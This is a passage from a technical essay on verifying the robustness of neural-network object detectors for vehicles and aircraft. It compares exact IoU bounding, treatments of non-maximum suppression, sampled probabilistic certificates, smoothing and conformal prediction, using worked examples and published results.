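| The label becomes the limit | limit ≥ stop, and limit ≥ no entry | no counterexample |

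This network is not robust, so no verifier could prove that it is. But it never reads the stop sign as a speed limit, because "no entry" always scores at least 0.5 higher than the limit. With the outputs in the order stop, no entry, limit, the last row takes two assertions in a VNN-LIB file:

```
(assert (>= Y[2] Y[0]))
(assert (>= Y[2] Y[1]))
```

The middle row of the table needs only the first assertion, so it is simpler to check, but it also forbids images in which the limit merely ranks second.

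A narrower ψ can make verification easier even when the network is robust. To prove full robustness, the verifier has to show that the stop sign's score stays above each of the 42 others, and a single loose bound leaves the whole query undecided. The loosest bounds will often belong to signs that look alike, and a narrower ψ can leave these out if the engineer can tolerate confusing them. But someone has to decide which of the 1,806 possible confusions (43 true signs times 42 wrong labels) are dangerous, which isn't always obvious. For example, reading a 70 km/h sign as 30 km/h makes the car slow down, but it could brake hard on a busy motorway.

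### Candidate boxes and their overlap

A detector has to locate objects as well as classify them. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of detectors, and the verification competition includes a reduced version of YOLOv2. According to Ladner and colleagues, the network divides a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and predicts five candidate boxes per cell, or 845 in total. Each box has 25 numbers: four for its position and size, one for confidence, and 20 class scores.

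*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) defines the confidence value, often called objectness, as the network's probability that the candidate contains an object. Ordinary software then reduces the 845 candidates to a short list of detections. It discards candidates with low confidence and applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which deletes any box that overlaps too much with a more confident box of the same class.

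To decide whether a detection is in the right place, engineers compare it with the true box, which a person has drawn or a simulator has supplied. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = overlap / (area of box 1 + area of box 2 − overlap)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. If a box of 10 by 10 pixels slides one pixel sideways, its IoU with the original position is 90/110, or about 0.82. After four pixels it is 60/140, or about 0.43. A common rule accepts a detection if the IoU is at least 0.5, which here allows a shift of up to about 3.3 pixels.

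### Missed, misclassified and invented objects

*Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv et al., 2024) expresses three kinds of detector failure as formulas. In these formulas, the image contains m true objects G₁, …, Gₘ, the detector outputs k detections D₁, …, Dₖ, and τ is the IoU threshold. ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ∨ means "or".

- Missed object: (k < m) ∨ ∃i ∀j: IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) < τ
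- Misclassified object: (k < m) ∨ ∃i ∀j: (IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) < τ ∨ the classes of Gᵢ and Dⱼ differ)
- Invented object: (k > m) ∨ ∃j ∀i: (IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) < τ ∨ the classes of Gᵢ and Dⱼ differ)

In words, the detector misses an object if no detection overlaps it enough. It misclassifies an object if no detection has both enough overlap and the right class. It falsely detects an object if some detection matches nothing in the scene. Every missed object also satisfies the formula for misclassification, and a stop sign detected as a speed limit sign is both a misclassified stop sign and a falsely detected speed limit sign.

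Comparing k and m catches errors that the rest of the formula misses. Suppose two pedestrians' boxes, each 10 pixels wide, are offset horizontally by four pixels. A single detection halfway between them has an IoU of 80/120 = 0.67 with both, so each pedestrian has a matching box, and only the condition k < m reveals the missing detection. Similarly, k > m catches a detector that reports one car twice.

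These formulas apply to the final list of detections, so a solver would also need an encoding of the software that produces the list. Elboher and colleagues leave that to future work and consider only images with one object and networks that output exactly one box. The formulas then no longer need counts, and "missed" and "invented" both reduce to IoU(G, D) < τ. A network that always outputs one box can still put it in the wrong place, but it cannot report an empty road, which is the failure that matters most to a pedestrian.

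### Which box has to be right

With many candidates, ψ also has to settle which of them must be right. Suppose a pedestrian stands on the border between two grid cells, and one candidate from each cell fits well. Their confidence values depend on a brightness change b between −0.2 and 0.2:

A = 0.5 + b and B = 0.5 − b

If the detector discards candidates with a confidence below 0.45, it discards A when b is below −0.05 and B when b is above 0.05, so neither candidate is kept at every brightness. The detector still always keeps a good box, because at every brightness one of the two has a confidence of at least 0.5.

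The two statements differ in the order of their quantifiers. Here, "for every input there is a box that is right" is true, but the stronger statement, "there is a box that is right for every input", is false. A verifier can prove the weaker statement by proving the stronger one, and many verifiers try only that because it is much easier. They pick the candidate that fits the recorded image and bound only that candidate's outputs. To verify the weaker statement directly, ψ must be the condition that all candidates fail on the same image, here A < 0.45 and B < 0.45. Bounding each output separately shows that each can fall to 0.3, but does not rule out both doing so on the same image. The verifier has to split the range of b at zero, which gives A ≥ 0.5 on the brighter half and B ≥ 0.5 on the darker half.

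The competition's YOLO benchmark counts a query as verified if at least one box predicts the same object, with enough confidence, under any allowed change to the image. This wording doesn't specify whether the same box must do so under every change or whether different boxes may do so under different changes. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) write in *IoUCert* that the competition's detector queries target only specific boxes and class predictions, which suggests something close to the first, stronger requirement. The benchmark's description gives a threshold for confidence but none for IoU, as was also the case a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

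Cohen and colleagues require that, for every input, the candidate with the highest objectness sufficiently overlaps the true box. A correct candidate lower in the list is not enough for a vehicle, because a wrong candidate may have higher confidence.

### Bounding the overlap

Even for a single box, IoU < 0.5 is not a linear inequality on the network's outputs. Take a true box with its left and bottom edges at 0 and its right and top edges at 10. If a predicted box differs only in its right edge r, the IoU rises linearly as r/10 until r reaches 10, then falls along the curve 10/r. If the top edge t also varies and both r and t are below 10, the IoU is r·t/100, a product of two unknowns. The function is neither convex nor concave, and it is not piecewise linear, so the encodings for ReLU networks cannot represent it exactly.

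Cohen and colleagues work in two stages. A standard verifier first computes a range for each of the four edges, and a separate calculation then finds how low the IoU can go within those ranges. Suppose the verifier has shown that every edge of the predicted box lies on or inside the true box, by at most one pixel. The left and bottom edges are then between 0 and 1, and the right and top edges between 9 and 10. The obvious way to continue is with interval arithmetic, one operation at a time:

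1. The width and height of the predicted box are each between 8 and 10, so its area is between 64 and 100.
2. The overlap with the true box is also between 64 and 100.
3. The union is 100 + area − overlap, so it lies between 100 + 64 − 100 = 64 and 100 + 100 − 64 = 136.
4. The IoU is at least 64/136 = 0.47.

This falls just short of the 0.5 threshold. The bound combines an overlap of 64 with a predicted area of 100, which is impossible, because a box inside the true box overlaps it with its whole area. (The same calculation gives an upper limit of 100/64 = 1.56, although no IoU can exceed 1.)

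The exact worst case is easy to find. Cohen and colleagues show that the IoU never decreases when one edge moves towards its true position, wherever the other three are. An edge that is too far in reduces the overlap, and one that is too far out increases the union. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves at most 16 boxes to check. In the example, the worst box is the smallest one, which runs from 1 to 9 in both directions and has an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64. This second calculation proves that the property holds, which the first does not. If the ranges are so wide that the left edge could pass the right edge, the method returns 0.

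They tested both calculations on a small network that locates a runway in synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, 256 by 256 pixels in size. With linear bound propagation supplying the ranges, the shares of boxes certified at the 0.5 threshold were:

| Pixel noise ε | One operation at a time | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |

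The network and the noise are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from how the verifier treats ψ. The gap was smaller for brightness changes of 0.004, at 77.8 per cent against 94.4 per cent. The first stage matters just as much, since neither calculation certified any boxes when plain interval arithmetic supplied the ranges for the edges.

The noise levels are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the original is the only image covered by these proofs that an 8-bit camera could record, as with the proofs for the two smaller boxes in the Boeing study. We can still learn about the encoding from the relative results, but very little about flying or driving.

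Cohen and colleagues also followed one landing approach and found that the box was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. Part of the reason is probably geometric. If all four edges are one pixel too far in, the IoU is 0.85 for a true box of 26 by 26 pixels but 0.56 for one of 8 by 8 pixels. A fixed IoU threshold is therefore much stricter, in pixels, for distant objects.

### Adding the overlap to the network

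The second stage of this method is exact only for the given ranges. It ignores any connection between the edges, such as a change in brightness that slides the whole box to the right. Elboher and colleagues keep these connections by adding layers to the end of the network that compute the overlap and the union. Finding the overlapping rectangle takes only maxima and minima, which ReLUs can express, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Few verifiers support division, so they rewrite the condition without it:

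IoU > τ exactly when overlap − τ · union > 0

For τ = 0.5 this simplifies to 3 · overlap > true area + predicted area. The smallest box in the example passes, since 192 is more than 164.

The paper describes the new condition as linear, which is true only if the areas are already known. The overlap area is a width times a height, and both depend on the image, as do the width and height of the predicted box. The study's verifier, α,β-CROWN, has to bound such products above and below with simpler functions, as with the world model's lighting, and relies on branching (splitting the problem into cases) to tighten the bounds. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends branching beyond the sign of a ReLU's input to operations with several inputs, such as multiplication.

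To rule out misclassification, Elboher and colleagues run one query on the IoU and another on the class. In the usual order, they search for counterexamples, compute quick bounds, and then run a complete search. In this last stage they alternate between the two queries, doubling the time limit after each round. If both queries succeed, the box is in the right place and has the right class for every input. Separating the queries is valid only because there is one box. With several candidates, one could have the right position and another the right class without any single detection being correct.

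They compared their encoding with the best version of the interval method of Cohen and colleagues, which here used a faster and looser form of bound propagation:

| Images | Method | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Cohen and colleagues | 240 | 0 | 440 | 0.011 |
| Handwritten digits | Elboher and colleagues | 183 | 240 | 257 | 2.73 |
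| Runways | Cohen and colleagues | 263 | 0 | 457 | 0.011 |
| Runways | Elboher and colleagues | 135 | 259 | 286 | 1.61 |

Elboher and colleagues emphasise that their method settles far more queries than the interval method. (For runways, their text gives a total of 434, but the table adds up to 394, and its two runway rows cover different numbers of queries.) The extra answers are all counterexamples, which the interval method cannot produce because it only computes bounds. The interval method did better on proofs for both sets of images and took a fraction of the time. An engineer would do well to run it first and keep the slower encoding for the queries it leaves open.

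The runway counterexamples also need some caution, because that detector's average IoU on ordinary test images was 0.52, barely above the threshold of 0.5. For many runways, the predicted box must have been wrong or nearly wrong even on the unperturbed image.

The study also reports results for a traffic-sign detector that takes 64-by-64-pixel images and has an average IoU of 0.73. With noise of 0.01, raising the threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7 increased the number of counterexamples among 100 images from 4 to 28 and then 58. With noise of 0.0001, the same increases in τ reduced the number of proofs from 100 to 84 and then 55. The choice of τ can therefore affect the verification result about as much as the network's training does.

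### Detectors with anchor boxes

The networks in both studies output one set of box coordinates directly, which is simpler than what most practical detectors do. YOLO and SSD, a similar detector, start from anchor boxes, a fixed set of box shapes at fixed places in the image. For each anchor, the network outputs four offsets that move and stretch it. In YOLOv2, the centre comes from a sigmoid of an offset, and the width is the anchor's width times e raised to another offset. Brückner and colleagues set out to verify such detectors without losing precision when converting offsets to boxes.

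The loss arises when a verifier converts the centre and width into separate ranges for the edges. If the true box again runs from 0 to 10, and the predicted box has a centre between 4 and 6 and a width between 9 and 10, its left edge can be anywhere from −1 to 1.5 and its right edge from 8.5 to 11. Considered separately, these ranges allow a box from 1.5 to 8.5, which is only 7 wide, even though the predicted width is never below 9. With the same limits vertically, they also allow a height of 7, which gives an IoU of 0.49, so the proof fails.

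IoUCert keeps the original limits and expresses them in terms of the edges:

8 ≤ left + right ≤ 12 and 9 ≤ right − left ≤ 10

The worst box that satisfies both runs from 1.5 to 10.5 horizontally and vertically. Its IoU is 72.25/108.75 = 0.66, and the proof succeeds. The sigmoid and the exponential cause no loss of precision because both are strictly increasing, so a range of offsets corresponds exactly to a range of centres or widths. Brückner and colleagues show that the highest and lowest IoU occur at one of 169 combinations of edges, and the program tries them all.

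The method must also determine which boxes the detector could output. It keeps every box whose highest possible confidence exceeds the largest guaranteed confidence of any box. If one box has a confidence between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could rank first, so both have to be right. This allows the top-ranked box to change from one input to the next, as it did for the pedestrian on the cell border. For that pedestrian, a first attempt over the full brightness range would fail because both confidences can fall to 0.3. Once the verifier splits the range at zero, only one box remains on each half, and its confidence is always at least 0.5.

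Brückner and colleagues verified an SSD and two YOLOv3 networks for finding runways, each with roughly 9 to 11 million parameters, and the competition's small YOLOv2 network on everyday photographs. For each network they picked 50 images at random from those it had handled correctly. The table gives the number proved robust to changes in brightness:

| Largest brightness change | SSD, 128 × 128 | YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | YOLOv3, 128 × 128 |
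|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 47 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 28 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

For almost all the remaining images, the verifier found a failure instead of running out of time. Average times ranged from about a second to twelve minutes per image. The brightness, contrast and motion blur changes are far larger than those in the earlier detector studies, but each depends on a single number. Noise that varies from pixel to pixel would be much harder to verify. The 12 proofs in the last row also seem implausible, because a brightness change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 should turn the whole picture black or white. They suggest that the encoding lets pixel values leave the valid range, which preserves the contrast.

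Tighter IoU bounds helped less than one might expect from the runway results of Cohen and colleagues. Brückner and colleagues built the older method into the same verifier and found their own bounds more than 50 per cent tighter, but the average time for the SSD at a brightness change of 0.1 fell only from 739 seconds to 731. Branch-and-bound compensates for a loose bound by splitting more often, and each split takes less computation. The choice of IoU bound matters most when the verifier makes only one pass.

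Changing how the networks pool values made a much bigger difference. Detectors usually shrink their internal pictures by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. Brückner and colleagues used the average instead, which is linear. For the YOLOv3 network with 64-by-64-pixel images, this reduced a standard accuracy score only from 86.9 to 86.6 per cent, while the verification time per image at a brightness change of 0.1 fell from 970 seconds to 20. Engineers who want such proofs should therefore consider verification when they choose an architecture.

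Newer YOLO versions still cannot be formally verified because they use attention layers or do without anchors. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of robust detector training, concludes more broadly that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets. It also mentions that Nirala and Sarkar trained a YOLOv2-based runway detector with interval bounds to make it easier to certify.

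### Joint limits on keypoints

Some perception networks locate particular points on an object, called keypoints, instead of drawing a box around it. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, study a network that finds 23 keypoints on a parked aeroplane, from which a second program computes the aeroplane's position and orientation relative to the camera. For each keypoint, the network outputs a heatmap, a small image in which brighter pixels are more likely to be the keypoint. The brightest pixel is the predicted location.

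Earlier methods gave each keypoint its own error limit. This is stricter than necessary, because the final position depends on all the errors together. Suppose there are two keypoints with horizontal errors e₁ and e₂. Their sum shifts the estimated position, their difference rotates the estimate, and the application tolerates up to 2 pixels of each:

−2 ≤ e₁ + e₂ ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ e₁ − e₂ ≤ 2

Setting the same separate limit for each keypoint would reject errors of 2 and 0 pixels, which are acceptable. Each limit could be no more than 1 pixel, because errors of 1.5 and 1.5 would add up to 3, which is too large. Luo and Liu write the tolerance as a list of linear inequalities on all 46 coordinate errors and check it with a mixed-integer program. The program's integer variables select which inequality fails and which pixel is brightest in each heatmap.

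If the program has no solution, the property is proved. If it has one, the property may still hold, because the program also allows heatmaps that the network cannot produce. In most cases, Luo and Liu can discard nearly all pixels in advance because those pixels can never be the brightest. With four pasted objects that did not cover the aeroplane, this cut the number of yes-or-no variables from about 94,000 to about 50.

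In the main experiment the input set consisted of all blends between an airport photograph and copies with a person or vehicle pasted in. The loosest tolerance was 10° of rotation, 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third, and stricter versions scaled all of these down. With one pasted object that did not cover the aeroplane, the shares of images were:

| Tolerance | No failure in 100 random blends | Proved with joint limits | Proved with separate limits |
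|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| Half | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| One fifth | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| One tenth | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

At half the tolerance, verification proves almost all images with joint limits and none without them. At one tenth, the gap between the verification and random testing results is harder to interpret. Some of the unproved images may have failures that 100 samples missed, but Luo and Liu attribute the gap to their overestimate of the possible heatmaps. They proved fewer images when the pasted objects partly covered the aeroplane. With four such objects and the full tolerance, they proved 51.6 per cent of images, although testing found no failures.

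The proofs concern keypoint errors in pixels. Luo and Liu used a linear approximation to convert the limits on position and orientation into pixel limits, so the guarantee in metres and degrees is only approximate.

### What happens at non-maximum suppression

None of these exact methods includes NMS as a detector runs it. This can make a proof misleading if its ψ accepts any correct candidate. Take a 10-by-10 true box and two candidates of the same size and class. One is one pixel to the right of the true box and has a confidence of 0.6, and the other is four pixels to the right and has a confidence of 0.7. Their IoUs with the true box are 0.82 and 0.43, so only the first is correct. Their IoU with each other is 70/130 = 0.54. If NMS deletes any box whose IoU with a more confident box exceeds 0.5, it removes the correct candidate and keeps the wrong one. The object then counts as missed.

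| Work | What has to be right | Treatment of NMS |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | position of the only box | none, as the network outputs one box |
| Elboher and colleagues | position and class of the only box | none, as the network outputs one box |
| YOLO benchmark in Ladner and colleagues | at least one candidate | left out, as ψ applies to the raw outputs |
| Brückner and colleagues | position and class of the most confident box | replaced by "keep the most confident box" |
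| Luo and Liu | all 23 keypoints together | none, as each heatmap has one maximum |

Brückner and colleagues' replacement would catch the error in this example, because the most confident box is the wrong one. They justify it by noting that NMS always keeps the most confident box, so a proof about that box still holds after NMS. However, their definition of a correct result requires exactly one detection, and the proof does not rule out a second, false detection elsewhere in the image. On a street with several pedestrians, the guarantee would cover only one of them.

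Encoding non-maximum suppression (NMS) exactly would mean comparing hundreds of candidate boxes, and each comparison depends on which boxes have already been removed. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes NMS but estimates the ranges of the network's outputs statistically, so its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

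## Settling for a probability to cover the complete detector

Exact methods leave out non-maximum suppression (NMS) and do not scale to detectors of practical size. A full-size YOLO takes a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, or about 1.2 million input values, and in its common versions outputs 25,200 candidate boxes. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation on such a network may need more than 5,000 GB of memory, about twenty times the combined memory of the eight graphics processors in their server. They therefore verify the whole pipeline, including NMS, and accept a stated chance of error.

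Two numbers describe that chance. The error rate α is the largest share of random perturbations that may make the detector fail, and β is the risk that unlucky sampling produces a false certificate. A typical certificate states, with 98 per cent confidence, that at most 2 per cent of random perturbations of one photograph make the detector miss a particular pedestrian. Statisticians call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct". Liu and colleagues argue that it is enough for common disturbances such as sensor noise, and that requiring robustness to every possible change often makes a network much less accurate.

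### The rules of non-maximum suppression

NMS works through the candidates in a loop, from the most confident box to the least. A solver would struggle with this loop, so Liu and colleagues work from three facts about its result, where ι is the confidence threshold and η is the overlap limit:

1. Every kept box has a confidence of at least ι.
2. If NMS deletes a box with a confidence of at least ι, it keeps another box of the same class that is at least as confident and has an IoU of at least η with the deleted one.
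3. Any two kept boxes of the same class have an IoU below η.

In their experiments ι is 0.25 and η is 0.45.

The failure they want to rule out is object disappearance. An object disappears if no kept box has both the right class and an IoU of at least τ with the true box. As a risk property on the final list of detections, this is

max over kept boxes of IoU(box, true box) · [right class] < τ

where the bracket is 1 if the class is right and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is 0 if the detector keeps nothing. The property concerns one object at a time, so a street with five pedestrians needs five certificates. It also doesn't count detections, so a single box halfway between two pedestrians can satisfy it for both.

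### Estimating the range of outputs

The method has three parts, and the first replaces bound propagation with sampling. This example again uses the 10-by-10 true box, with two candidates of the same size and class. Candidate A is one pixel to the right of the true box and has a confidence of 0.60. Candidate B is four pixels to the right and has a confidence of 0.53. To keep the example small, only the confidences vary.

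1. Run the network on a batch of random perturbations and record the largest change in each output, say 0.032 for A's confidence and 0.04 for B's.
2. Run it on a new, independent batch and find the smallest factor c by which the recorded changes must grow to cover every new output. If the worst new case changes B's confidence by 0.05, then c = 0.05/0.04 = 1.25.
3. Multiply every recorded change by c. A's confidence now ranges from 0.56 to 0.64, and B's from 0.48 to 0.58.

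The second batch has to settle only one number, c, however many outputs the network has. Liu and colleagues take the required batch size from a general theorem about optimisation with random constraints:

N ≥ 2·ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2·ln(2/α)/α

For an error rate of 1 per cent and a confidence of 99.9 per cent, α is 0.01 and β is 0.001. The right-hand side is 1,381.55 + 2 + 1,059.66 = 2,443.21, so 2,444 samples are enough. Estimating a separate number for each of the 25,200 boxes would make the last two terms 25,200 times as large. Even at 2 per cent error and 98 per cent confidence, the formula would then require more than 11 million samples.

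The formula is conservative. If more than 1 per cent of perturbations needed a factor larger than c, each sample would have more than a 1 per cent chance of being one of them. The chance that none of 688 samples was one would be less than 0.99⁶⁸⁸, which is already below 0.1 per cent.

### Checking suppression over the whole range

The second part treats the ranges as given and asks whether NMS could lose the object for any combination of outputs within them. It involves no sampling. The solver looks for a safe candidate, which has to meet two conditions throughout the ranges:

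- It always has the right class, a confidence of at least ι, and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.
- No badly placed box can delete it. A badly placed box is one of the right class whose IoU with the true box is below τ. It could delete the candidate if its confidence were at least ι and no lower than the candidate's, and the two overlapped by at least η.

One safe candidate is enough to prove that the object never disappears. If NMS keeps the candidate, the object has a correct detection. If NMS deletes it, rule 2 guarantees a kept box of the same class that is at least as confident and overlaps the candidate by at least η. The second condition ensures that this box is not badly placed, so it is a correct detection. The proof does not depend on the order in which NMS removes the boxes.

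With τ = 0.5, candidate A meets the first condition because its IoU with the true box is 0.82. B's IoU with the true box is only 0.43, but B overlaps A by 0.54, so it can delete A whenever B's confidence is at least as high as A's. The ranges allow this, and the solver returns a suspected failure in which A has a confidence of 0.56 and B has 0.58.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because they require the same candidate to be right across the whole input range. The pedestrian on the border between two grid cells would fail the test at a confidence threshold of 0.45, because one candidate is good at high brightness and another at low, even though the detector always keeps a good box.

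Liu and colleagues encode the search as a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, which can represent areas exactly. The search takes only 4.9 seconds per object on average because they first discard candidates that cannot affect the result. Unlike their definition, the pseudo-code in their appendix compares a candidate only with boxes whose class is in doubt, so it would miss B, whose class is certain. This may be a slip in the write-up, but the definition is the safer basis for a reimplementation.

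### Removing outputs the network cannot produce

A suspected failure may be an artefact of treating each output separately. For example, if noise raises or lowers both confidences together, so that B always stays at least 0.05 below A, the network never produces 0.56 and 0.58 at once. The third part estimates the distance from the suspected output to the nearest output the network can produce, then removes a ball of that radius, centred on the suspected output, from the range.

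The distance to the nearest of 2,000 sampled outputs would overstate this radius, because some unsampled output may be closer. The method corrects it to

(near − C·(far − near)) / (1 + 2C)

where "near" and "far" are the distances from the suspected output to the closest and farthest samples. C comes from measuring how close sampled outputs typically lie to each other. With near = 0.05, far = 0.10 and C = 0.1, the radius is 0.0375. Every combination in which B catches up with A lies within 0.02 of the suspected one, so the cut removes them all. A is now a safe candidate, and the method certifies the object.

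The method reports "unsafe" if the radius is 0.01 or less or if it runs out of refinement rounds, so "unsafe" often means only that the method could not certify the object. Each refinement round adds another α to the error rate. With one round and α and β both at 0.99 per cent, the final certificate allows 2 per cent error at 98 per cent confidence. This certificate requires 37,000 runs of the network per object: 30,000 to find the shape of the range, 5,000 for the factor c and 2,000 for the refinement.

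### What the error rate refers to

An α of 1 per cent in the sampling step means at most 1 per cent of perturbations drawn from the chosen distribution around one recorded image give outputs outside the estimated range. It does not mean the detector handles 99 per cent of scenes, and a rare or deliberately chosen perturbation may still make it fail.

What counts as "rare" depends on the distribution. In most of the experiments, each of the 1.2 million input values changes independently by a random amount between −ε and ε. These changes nearly cancel out, so the average brightness of the picture typically moves by only about 0.0005ε. A picture that is brighter by ε everywhere lies inside the same pixel box, but no realistic number of samples would include anything like it. Such changes in light are common on the road. The theorem holds for any distribution that yields independent samples,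 so an engineer can sample random brightness shifts instead, but must first anticipate that they matter. Liu and colleagues name the assumed distribution as the main limitation of their method.

We can also get the same guarantee with much less computation by running the complete detector, NMS included, on random perturbations and checking whether it ever loses the object. If the object survives 194 independent perturbations, we can be 98 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of all such perturbations remove it. The longer method is stricter because its NMS check also covers combinations of outputs that did not appear in any sample, so an object that survives by a narrow margin can pass the simple test and fail the longer one.

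### Results on full-size detectors

Liu and colleagues tested eight medium and large networks from the YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 families on 100 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, which show 527 objects. The noise was at most one or two brightness steps of an 8-bit camera. (With more, the detectors failed so easily that comparing methods became pointless.) As a check, they subjected every object to a million further random perturbations. For the largest networks, with τ = 0.5, the results were:

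| Detector | Largest change | Objects that passed the check | Share of these certified | Share of certified objects that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 1/255 | 387 | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| YOLOv5x | 2/255 | 372 | 90.6% | 99.7% |
| YOLOv8x | 1/255 | 385 | 95.1% | 100% |
| YOLOv8x | 2/255 | 370 | 89.7% | 99.7% |
| YOLO11x | 1/255 | 390 | 94.9% | 98.9% |
| YOLO11x | 2/255 | 379 | 85.2% | 99.4% |

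In the YOLO11x row for 1/255, the method certified about 374 objects, about four of which failed the check. This is compatible with the guarantee, which allows some failures. The roughly 140 objects that failed the check in all presumably include many that the detector misses even in the original photograph. Removing impossible outputs raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the network and the noise.

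The only evidence from the road is a test on 40 images from the researchers' own autonomous vehicles. Every certified object passed the check, but the changes were at most two thirds of a brightness step, and the paper does not report how many objects were certified.

### Smoothing the detector

An older approach gives a guarantee against deliberate attacks by changing the detector. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds strong random noise to 2,000 copies of an image, cleans each copy with a denoising network, runs an ordinary detector on each, and outputs the median of each box coordinate. The method treats the whole pipeline as a black box, so it covers NMS without encoding it.

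A small attack on the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the median cannot move far. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 and an attack of size 0.36, the median must stay between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the coordinates from the unattacked image. If those percentiles are 9.2 and 10.6 for the right edge of a box, no attack of that size can push the median edge outside that interval. The only remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the percentiles, for which Chiang and colleagues require 99.999 per cent confidence.

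The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Spread evenly over a 640-by-640 colour image, an attack of size 0.36 changes each value by about a twelfth of one brightness step. Guaranteeing performance against even such small attacks reduced a YOLOv3 detector's average precision on ordinary images from 48.66 to 31.93 per cent. The certified average precision under attack was 4.21 per cent, which is probably too low, because an actual attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1 percentage points. The method also needs 2,000 detector runs per frame, so a car processing 30 frames a second would have to run its detector 60,000 times a second.

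The certificate applies only to the smoothed detector. Liu and colleagues leave the original detector unchanged but give up the guarantee against deliberate attacks.

### Limiting how fast outputs can change

*LipSSD* builds a limited Lipschitz constant into each layer that computes the class scores, which caps how much the layer's output can change for a given change in its input. If a score can change by no more than the size of the attack, a score of 0.60 cannot fall below 0.45 unless the attack exceeds 0.15. Running such a detector takes no more computation than running an ordinary one, although training takes about twice as long.

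On KITTI, a dataset of real road scenes, the constrained detector scored 76.8 on a standard accuracy measure, against 79.8 for the ordinary version. Under an attack of size 1 on the box positions, it scored 70.4, while the ordinary detector fell to 27.5. At size 3, the scores were 48.9 and 7.0. These results cover only the particular attacks tested, and a stronger attack might lower the scores further. The design comes with no certificate, because the layers that position the boxes remain unconstrained and NMS is unchanged.

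### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees that boxes are large enough on average over a dataset, without considering perturbations. Engineers run the detector on labelled calibration images, record how far each predicted edge was from the true one, and widen future boxes by a high percentile of those errors. With 99 calibration boxes and a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent per edge, the margin is the 90th smallest error. A box has four edges, so the chance that at least one falls short is at most 40 per cent, and at least 60 per cent of widened boxes should contain the whole object.

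*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) allowed the same 10 per cent error per edge on three driving datasets, used far more calibration boxes, and reports coverage of 75, 74 and 72 per cent. Coverage exceeds the guaranteed 60 per cent because errors in different edges tend to occur in the same boxes. Scaling each margin by the detector's estimate of its uncertainty gave tighter boxes, with coverage of 70 to 72 per cent. For aircraft, *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) targeted 70 per cent coverage and reports 73.9 to 77.1 per cent, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side.

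The guarantee requires the new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Ries and colleagues tested the detector on a dataset it was not trained on, and coverage held. But they also calibrated the margins on that dataset, so the test does not show whether coverage would hold if a car used margins calibrated in one city while driving in another.

Overall coverage of 75 per cent is also compatible with much lower coverage in the cases that matter most, such as pedestrians at night. And the calculation leaves out any object that the detector misses, because there is no box to widen. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) addresses missed objects, but guarantees only that an image has at least as many predictions as true objects, wherever the boxes lie, so two boxes on a parked car would make up for a missed pedestrian.

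### The case for insisting on worst-case proofs

A sampled certificate is not sound, which is a problem for those who want worst-case proofs. A counterexample may exist, and the certificate does not indicate what it looks like. Perturbations from an attacker are not drawn at random, nor are those from a dirty lens, which affects every frame in the same way.

The YOLO experiments partly support this objection. Liu and colleagues also attacked their detectors by adjusting the pixels step by step to reduce the overlap with the true box. The lowest IoU the attack reached differed from the certified lower limit by 0.39 to 0.53 on average. These are absolute differences, so they do not show which of the two was lower. A sound lower limit could never lie above the result of an attack, but a limit based on random noise usually will. If the attack result were 0.5 below the limit, for instance, an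 object with a certified IoU of 0.8 would drop to 0.3 and count as missed.

Very low error rates also take many runs to establish. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the sample formula gives about 43 million runs for an error rate of one in a million, and those runs would cover only one object in one image.

The objection is weakest for sensor noise, which is random and measurable, and strongest for stickers, dirt and changes in light. For some of these, such as a uniform change in brightness, exact verifiers already give worst-case answers on reduced YOLOv3 networks with images of 128 by 128 pixels. But a full-size input has 25 times as many pixels, and a pedestrian who is 40 pixels tall in it is only 8 pixels tall in the smaller image. A smaller detector chosen because it can be verified may therefore miss a larger share of distant pedestrians, even in unperturbed images.

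## Do the encoded inputs include the scenes a vehicle meets?

A guarantee, whether exact or statistical, applies only to inputs that an engineer has chosen in advance. Whether those inputs include what a car's camera records on a wet evening in an unfamiliar town is a question of fact. Each way of describing inputs needs its own test:

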